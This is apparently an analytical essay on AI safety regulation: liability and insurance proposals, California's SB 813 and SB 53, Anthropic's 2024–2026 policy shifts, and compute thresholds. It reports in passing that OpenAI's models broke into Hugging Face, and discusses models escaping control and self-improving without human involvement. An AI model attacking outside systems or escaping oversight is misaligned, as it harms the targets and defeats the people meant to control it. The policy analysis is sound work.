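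Insurers may not be able to price this risk accurately, because they normally learn from past losses, and there are hardly any for catastrophes. A developer with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and one with a 0.5% risk has a 95% chance. A decade without a catastrophe would barely help an insurer tell them apart, so the insurer would have to rely on the same disputed tests as everyone else.

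The record of insurers as regulators is mixed as well. Trout collects cases in which they enforced safety codes and paid for research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. His remedy is a single specialist insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also bar developers from setting up their own insurance subsidiaries. A mutual would put developers in charge of judging each other. They would have reason to be strict, since each would help pay for the others' disasters, but they would also all want to keep standards cheap. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research, though a mandate could bring companies like it a great deal of business.

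### Near misses and punitive damages

Another fix is to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a model and proposes strict liability, which means victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers would be liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them, and would have to insure against that liability.

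Near misses are more common than catastrophes, which makes them a better basis for incentives. Suppose they are ten times as common, so that the safeguard cuts their yearly chance from 10% to 5%. If a near miss could cost the $5 billion developer everything it has, the safeguard would be worth $250 million to it, ten times as much as under liability for catastrophes alone. A developer that could afford a charge of $40 billion per near miss would gain the full $2 billion. (Trout would cap the liability, so the law he proposes would not go that far.)

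But someone has to decide how close an incident came to disaster. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without killing anyone, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the attack might easily have become a catastrophe. A developer that has to pay for near misses also has a reason to hide them, and outsiders often need its help to find out what happened. METR, an independent evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services to investigate the attack. OpenAI provided them free, and METR used a model from the same family as one of those that carried out the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

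Punitive damages would let a court charge a developer for the disaster it risked as well as the harm it did. SB 1047 allowed them, but only under California's general rule, which requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud. A developer with an honest but poor plan would usually not have owed them. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, nine times that would be $90 million, far less than the $40 billion needed in the example. A small company may also be unable to pay punitive damages, just as it may be unable to pay ordinary ones.

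### Regulators for hire

The letter to Newsom links its suggestion of private regulators to Hadfield and Clark's article. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI directly, while industry standards leave decisions about society's values to unelected people. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of accidents, and private firms apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve those outcomes. Every developer must hire one of these firms, which sets detailed requirements, monitors compliance and can impose fines. The government audits the firms and withdraws licences from those that fail.

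Hadfield and Clark hope that competition among regulators will draw money and talent into better methods of oversight, including AI tools that check other AI systems. Developers can choose their regulator and switch to another, so they might pick the most lenient. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, addresses this danger by having regulators compete on cost and convenience while the government holds them all to the same outcomes.

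That answer works where the government can measure outcomes. Hadfield and Clark give the example of fraudulent bank transactions, which happen often enough to count. Catastrophes are so rare that even a bad regulator would probably have a clean record after ten years, so the government would face the same problem as an insurer. Officials would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes technical knowledge they are assumed to lack. A licensed firm would still know much more about a developer than a reader of its published policy does, but there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could ruin the firm.

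Private regulators would also have the same staffing problem as auditors, since many experts have ties to the developers. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a related proposal, suggests making these experts sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Stricter rules of this kind would leave fewer qualified people to hire or appoint.

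### What was left of SB 813

California came close to creating a market of this kind. The first version of SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage involving a model that was certified at the time, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to get a certificate, but a weaker reason to choose a strict certifier. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill later changed.

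Legislators later replaced this scheme with a state commission. According to the California State Assembly, the commission would have published minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced safety standards" for systems that go well beyond it. That was close to the race to the top that Anthropic had in mind, but the commission and its standards were also dropped from the bill. The Senate approved the rest by 37 votes to 0, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

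The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may take money from the companies they assess if the payment doesn't depend on the result. An executive order that Newsom signed nine days later moved the deadline up to May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

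Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the companion law that sets up a register of auditors, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 still lets companies assess themselves. The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire a verification organization, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable.

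SB 813's only incentive applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq calls the meaning unclear, but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. SB 1047 had a similar phrase, but it made the quality of the safety plan relevant, while SB 813 makes it relevant that an audit took place, without mentioning what the auditor found. A victim's lawyer could presumably use a damning report against the company, but a company that expects such a report can choose not to commission an audit.

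OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would get its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 may still become the basis for something stronger. Newsom's order asked for expert advice by mid-November on having the new organizations check frontier developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

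### The incentives in force

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, so as of December 2026 it gives developers no legal incentive. SB 53 is in force, but it contains only a weak form of the first mechanism because it names threats without requiring a reasonable response to them. It also penalizes developers that break their own promises, though late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly.

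The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks. Its AI Office also sees the full policies of companies that sign the code of practice, so it can compare them and question their quality. Neither the EU's act nor SB 53 makes developers insure against catastrophes or hire a private regulator, and neither ties liability to the quality of a safety plan, which SB 1047 would have done.

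That leaves the general law on negligence, nuisance and unfair business practices, which applied to AI companies before any of these acts. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on it. If the case reaches judgment, a court may have to decide whether a frontier developer's precautions were adequate, using laws that don't define adequate precautions.

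## Avoiding prescriptive rules, and the later call for power to block models

In 2024 Anthropic thought it was too early for the law to define adequate precautions. It wanted developers to work those out themselves and the state to act mostly after a catastrophe. By June 2026 it was asking for the government to have the power to take a dangerous model off the market, and by the end of November it wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training one.

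### The argument for flexibility

In his August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a dilemma created by the speed of AI progress. He expected that serious misuse might become possible within one to three years, so some rules were urgent. But the methods for reducing the risk were changing just as quickly, and many were still open research problems. If a legislature wrote a list of required measures into law, companies would have to keep complying with it after it had stopped making anyone safer.

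Amodei's solution was regulation that is "very adaptable". It could rely on outside auditors, on incentives that let companies choose their methods, or on a requirement to have a safety process, without prescribing its content. The October post's call for policies like Anthropic's RSP follows from this reasoning. The law would require developers to have a policy, but they could replace a test in it as soon as the test stopped working.

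The argument is a reason for legislators not to write technical measures into a statute, but it doesn't rule out leaving them to an agency, which can revise its own rules much faster than a legislature can amend a law. To argue against agency rules as well, Anthropic needed the further claim that in 2024 nobody, in government or outside it, knew enough to write good ones. Amodei also had a political reason for restraint. He warned that if the first rules were burdensome or illogical, people would come to associate all regulation of catastrophic risk with bad rules.

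He did not expect these conditions to last. Prescriptive rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and cars, and he thought they might suit AI "in as little as 2-3 years" (August 2026 to August 2027), once the industry had better-established practices. He also forecast that serious misuse could become possible as early as August 2025, up to two years before the industry was ready for such rules, so regulation would have to be adaptable in the meantime.

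### The July 2024 amendments

Anthropic had already applied this reasoning to SB 1047 in July. The bill did not list safeguards either. It let each developer write its own protocol, but the protocol had to specify tests, and the results that would show a model was safe enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Anthropic worried most about combining the Frontier Model Division's guidance with enforcement before any harm occurred, since a court could order a developer to shut down a model or delete its weights. Developers who departed from the guidance, even for a good reason, would risk a lawsuit, so most would treat it as law.

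Anthropic's amendments removed the division and nearly all pre-harm enforcement, and relied instead on the deterrent effect of shared liability after a catastrophe.

Critics of the amendments replied that some disasters cannot be remedied in court, since no court can compensate people killed in a pandemic. The bill's main way of preventing a catastrophe was to allow lawsuits before any harm occurred. Deterrence suits accidents that a society can survive and learn from, but Anthropic was warning about worse ones.

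They also pointed out that a new agency would need two or three years to become useful, so anyone who expected dangerous models within that time should want it founded at once. On that estimate, an agency founded in late 2024 would have been ready between late 2026 and late 2027, when Amodei thought prescriptive rules might start to make sense. An agency founded in 2027 would be ready in 2029 or 2030.

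Anthropic could answer that the agency would have spent those years writing bad guidance. But an agency can hire scientists and test models before it has the power to punish anybody. Anthropic's objection was a reason to withhold that power for a few years, and yet it asked the legislature to drop the agency altogether. (Newsom's veto would have ended the division in any case.)

The legislature made only some of the changes, and Amodei found traces of the old approach in the amended bill. The state's Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors, whose work would include judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". The state might therefore reintroduce official guidance through the audits. Amodei also called the Attorney General's remaining power to seek early court orders "a vector for overreach".

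### The framework of June 2026

Amodei kept to this position for almost two years. In June 2025 he still asked only for a national transparency standard in a New York Times article, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. On 10 June 2026 he wrote that it was time for binding regulation, as Turan reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026).

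The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay applies only to the largest developers. It keeps the duties to publish and adds independent evaluation, security duties, and a government power to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Anthropic described that power as going beyond current law and the proposals then before Congress.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report, then publish a review on whether it agrees with the company's estimate of each risk. By contrast, the Illinois audit only checks whether a developer followed its own policy. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies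 rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. It also admits that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist yet.

The security duties cover the weights, the training systems and the people who work on them. Developers would hire or assemble teams to attack their own defences, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness the teams found and which ones had been fixed. Protection should match the consequences of a theft, but the framework sets no specific level. It does cover insider threats, which Anthropic had partly excluded from its own security standard in May 2025.

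The new agency could act against a developer in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

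The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Fines for skipping an evaluation or failing to report an incident would rise with the company's worldwide revenue, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power, and lets lawmakers choose among them. One would require the agency to ask a court for every remedy. Another, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own view of how risky a model is. An official with a grudge against a company would then have few grounds for acting against it. But if a developer and its evaluator both overlooked a danger that the agency's own scientists had found, the agency could act only by faulting the evaluation.

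### The comparison with aviation

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the law to treat frontier models like aeroplanes, and he named the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the example to follow. Models would go through technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. Two years earlier, he had cited aerospace as an example of the kind of mature industry AI might come to resemble.

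The comparison with the FAA makes the framework sound stricter than it is. The FAA judges a new airliner against detailed engineering standards, and no airline can carry passengers in it until the FAA has certified the design. Anthropic's framework contains no such standards, only the phrase "significant risk". A developer can also release a model without permission, because the framework's agency acts only after it finds one of the four violations. The evaluator reviews the developer's risk report, which is due every six months, so a new model could be in use for months before a published review covers it.

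In Amodei's defence, AI developers don't have the decades of accidents and tests that aviation's standards are based on. He chose the comparison mainly because aeroplanes, like cars and drugs, are essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly designed. He also wrote that the most powerful systems might one day look more like nuclear material than like aircraft and need harsher rules, but that nobody should get ahead of events. Less than six months later he was asking for harsher rules, though in the meantime his company had written a bill with weaker ones.

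### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), treats the draft as the June framework in legal form. That is fair for the duties to test, publish and report, but much less so for the power to block a model.

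| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, perhaps with a licence or an official rating | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| When the government can block | After any of four violations, including a missing or inadequate evaluation | When there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
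| Who decides | The agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| An evaluator's finding of serious risk | Enough for the agency to act | Not binding on the court |
| Standards a regulator can update | For evaluators at least | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

The draft also bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. An evaluator that discovers an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department still has to argue the danger from scratch, and the court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode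 noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model would let a competent criminal gang shut down a regional power grid. To block the model, the government's lawyers would have to persuade a judge that such an attack is imminent, though nobody can yet say which gang would use the model or when. They would also have to estimate the likely damage at more than $1 billion. If the best estimate were $600 million and a few deaths, the draft would give them no grounds to block the model.

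The thresholds mirror California's AI laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. But California uses them to define the dangers a developer has to plan for. They are far harder to meet as a condition for stopping a model, especially when the harm must also be "imminent". Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused damage on this scale. But the court would have to decide what the next model could do, and past incidents are little evidence of that.

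There is a decent argument for involving a court, because the power to switch off a company's main product is large and Anthropic had offered court enforcement as a safeguard in its framework. Hashim also credits the draft with good security rules, and with covering escaped models and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that, without any licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Calvin said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". He thought that the draft, together with its limits on state action, would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than existing law does.

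The draft was also rigid, which is strange in a bill from Anthropic, because in 2024 the company mainly called for regulation that could adapt quickly. Developers would have kept their flexibility, but the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for the safety of models, so only Congress could have tightened them.

Anthropic answered only some of the complaints. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive.

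### Five principles and a waiting period

The next proposal came six weeks later. Amodei had prepared the ground in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

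1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test the models. The government can block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined administrative process.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
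4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, no developer may use a substantially more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency can extend this period considerably.
5. The government can stop the training or use of a model whose abilities have passed certain limits without matching progress in safety and security.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, adds that companies would remain liable for harm under ordinary law even if they followed all the new rules. The most important change since June is the focus on what happens before release, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Licensed testers would also replace the self-certification in the October draft.

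Amodei wants the fourth principle, the most unusual one, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He doesn't think today's models can do this, but says models may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the principle to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The principle includes a wait so that people can study the new model before it influences the next one.

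If the rule makes every model wait *d* days before it can help build the next, there can be at most 365/*d* generations a year, even if training takes no time. The mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability, so the last column gives the total delay over six waits.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Delay over six generations |
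|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

The first row shows what Anthropic has promised to do voluntarily, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's own wait might grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by then.

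Outsiders have no good way to check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. It still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to verify because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

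A law requiring this wait would have to solve the same problem. The developer could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait, so progress would continue at the older model's pace. The rule applies only to a "substantially" more capable model, which would reward developers for advancing in small steps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two further models on 9 November. An agency would have to decide whether each such step was large enough to trigger the wait.

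### Too weak and too strong

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI also objected to the legal proposal, saying nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

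The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, explained its disagreement in more detail. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that (Amodei puts it at usually six to twelve months at most), so Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

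This dispute depends mostly on how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. A series of two- or three-month waits could provide a useful part of that time if it takes a year or two, but would hardly matter if it takes ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about this without arguing for it. That is a fair complaint about the essay, though Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement.

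Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue against approving models one at a time. They say nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Anthropic started from the same uncertainty in 2024 and concluded that the state should not yet judge safety plans in advance, whereas Westover and Sheffield conclude that it should not let the companies proceed. Their objection does little to weaken the case for the waiting period, which would apply whatever the tests found. An advantage of such a prescriptive rule is that an inspector can check a date without deciding what a test result means.

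From the other side, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He said Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not at all about the officials who could block it. The June framework addressed this concern by proposing limits on the agency's discretion. The November principles weaken that protection because they let the agency extend a waiting period considerably at its own discretion, which could hold back one company while a rival moves ahead. President Trump objects more broadly that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

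### Reversal or planned sequence

The timing fits well with the 2024 letter, in which Amodei said that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years. The framework appeared 22 months after the letter, and the waiting period 27 months after.

Amodei's earlier reason for avoiding prescriptive rules fits much less well with the later call for power to block models. He had expected such rules to follow from better-established practices, but in June 2026 Anthropic still called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young". By then, Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger real. If immature methods justified keeping power over models from the state in 2024, they were still an argument against granting that power in 2026. If a serious enough danger outweighs that argument, the critics of the July amendments were right that the state should have started to prepare earlier.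 Amodei partly admitted this in June 2026, when he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

Anthropic reversed its position on pre-harm enforcement. In 2024 it tried to remove most of the state's power to act before a catastrophe, and it saw even court orders as risky. In 2026 it asked for an agency that could block a release before anyone had been harmed. Its position on prescriptive rules changed later and by less. The June framework still left the choice of safeguards to developers, much as Anthropic had wanted in its 2024 letter, and only the waiting period restricts how they may build their next model.

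The October draft does not fit a planned sequence. Its test for blocking a model was whether a catastrophe was imminent, one of the few grounds for early action that Anthropic would accept in July 2024. Within six months the company had proposed a strong regulator, drafted a bill with a weak one, and then proposed a stronger one than before.

Amodei has promised that passing as much of the five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock agrees with many of them but expects Anthropic to oppose strong legislation in practice. He has suggested testing this by writing the federal law that the essay describes and letting Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

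## Which companies, models and risks the rules would cover

The third element of Anthropic's October 2024 proposal, "simplicity and focus", was vague about whom the rules would cover. Anthropic wanted rules "as surgical as possible" and warned that complexity makes it harder to predict what a law will do in practice.

Anthropic partly explained what it meant by "surgical" in the post's answers to sceptics. The rules would address catastrophic risks and apply to the models that cost the most to train. Quick tests would identify models that couldn't cause a catastrophe, and developers could release those without further delay. Anthropic named no threshold. The closest it came was saying that a base model needs "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs", the chips used for training.

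The promised quick exit works for a model that fails easy tests of dangerous knowledge, but by February 2026 Anthropic's own models passed most of its quick biological tests, so the company could no longer clear them that way. Anthropic's June 2026 framework offers a smaller relief. It would require a new system card only if a model is materially more capable in one of the listed risk areas than the developer's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

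The list of risks has changed as well. The 2024 post covered cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomous behaviour. In July 2025 Anthropic said that safety policies must address CBRN weapons and autonomy, and did not mention cyberattacks. The 2026 framework restored cyberattacks to the list, added automated research, and kept only the biological part of CBRN. In it, Anthropic also calls for a government agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and expects the list of risks to need adjusting too. A focused law needs such reviews, since Anthropic itself changed its list twice in twenty months.

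### Where the lines are

Most of the rules start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Training a model at the lower threshold costs about $14 million.

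Many of the rules also include a test of the company's size. As an example, take two invented developers, one large and one small. The large one has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends $12 billion a year developing it. The small one has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $150 million.

| Rule | Training compute | Money | Large developer | Small developer |
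|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue last year for the full duties | Full duties | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25, or designated by the Commission | No test | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Over 10^26 | Over three years: more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; top tier more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Top tier | Not covered |
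| Anthropic's examples, July 2025 | No figure | About $100 million revenue a year, or about $1 billion on research or capital spending | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue a year, or over $1 billion on AI research and development | Covered | Not covered |

The three state laws are simple in at least one way, because a developer can work out its status once for all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard. According to the text in AGORA, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties in California. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk.

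The states reached the $500 million figure in stages. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to spare small startups, and legislators later raised it. According to PYMNTS, New York's original RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for models above 10^26 operations, and it also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

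That change made the law simpler but created a gap, because a laboratory with rich investors can train a very powerful model without earning any revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bills, calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, so such a laboratory would have had no obligations under it.

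*Congress moves at tech pace* credits the FRONTIER Act with fixing this, because its lowest tier has no revenue test. The fix is only partial. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires both revenue and spending for the higher tiers, where the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin. A laboratory that spent $9 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover that laboratory fully, since it asks for revenue or spending. (The bill as introduced prints its compute line as "10✖26", which is 260. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has the intended number.)

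Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill's supporters say it covers only a "handful of companies", as one of them put it in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Its top tier contains about five companies.

The EU law is the only one in the table that covers the small developer. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, however small the company. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as systemic risks (European Commission, 2025), which no state regulator can do under the three American laws. For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at 10^23 operations.

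### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise Europe's lower threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would let developers rebut the presumption of risk. The European Commission could change the threshold without new legislation, but it still hadn't committed to doing so in April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

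The same threshold also misses more dangerous models every year. Anthropic estimated in its 2024 policy that better algorithms were worth a 2.8-fold increase in computing power annually. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.6 × 10^25 in a year, and less than 10^25 in two years and three months.

DeepSeek gave an early example. Its V3 model uses 37 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per fragment:

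6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek built R1, the model it released in January 2025, on V3 with comparatively little further training. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. Three months earlier, Anthropic had treated scores on that test as evidence of growing danger. Its best model at the time scored 65.0%.

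Some dangerous systems are much smaller still. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new ones. These were only computer designs, and making any of the agents would be a separate task. But the experiment supports the claim in Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that small, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the largest. California's legislators later wrote similarly in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day need additional legislation.

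The best argument for using compute as the threshold is that it only determines who has to run tests. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether companies can determine their status early and easily and whether outsiders can check it.

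Definitions based on capability do badly on those criteria. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Such a definition matches the danger more closely, but a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing. Anthropic suggests in its 2026 framework that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

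The defence works for harmless models above the line, whose developers do some unnecessary testing, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody has to test. The remedy is to lower the line as algorithms improve and rely on the size test to exempt small companies, as Anthropic did when it chose 10^25. The FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official to consider algorithmic efficiency but lets that official only raise the thresholds, not lower them.

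### Regulating the model, the use or the company

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how the system was used. Anthropic's main argument against organising the rules by use was that nobody can classify a general chatbot that way. It also argued that the base model is the easiest thing to track because training one takes so much money and scarce hardware.

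Anthropic conceded that distinctions by use may make more sense when a business builds a model into its own product, but said many such products still let customers type what they like, so the model can in principle do any task. For example, a shop's chatbot may be able to discuss virology unless someone has restricted its topics.

One objection is that computers are general-purpose too. Someone can use a laptop to write a novel or attack a hospital, and the law punishes the attacker, not the manufacturer. But a laptop doesn't supply the expertise an attacker lacks, and its maker can't see what the owner does with it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can read a request and refuse it. Punishing the user also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing.

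Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more difficult objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A customer could use the same persuasive email for marketing or for fraud, so the model that writes it has no way to distinguish the two uses. The danger depends on who sends the email, to whom and with what link. They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters.

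They are right about fraudulent email, and probably about much of the work of cyberattacks too, since finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Anthropic's conduct supports their argument. When it held back Claude Mythos Preview, it gave access to selected operators of critical infrastructure, choosing customers by who they were and what they would do with the model. Half of its 2026 framework concerns defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software faster. Anthropic expects AI's effect on hacking to spread "well beyond the handful of developers" its rules would cover.

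The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because a working protocol is dangerous no matter who has it. Also, nobody could know that Mythos Preview needed a restricted release until it had been tested, and only its developer was in a position to test it. Newsom's concern about where a model is used applies better to accidents than to attacks. A faulty model does more damage in a power station than in a shop, but an attacker can get help from a model deployed in either place.

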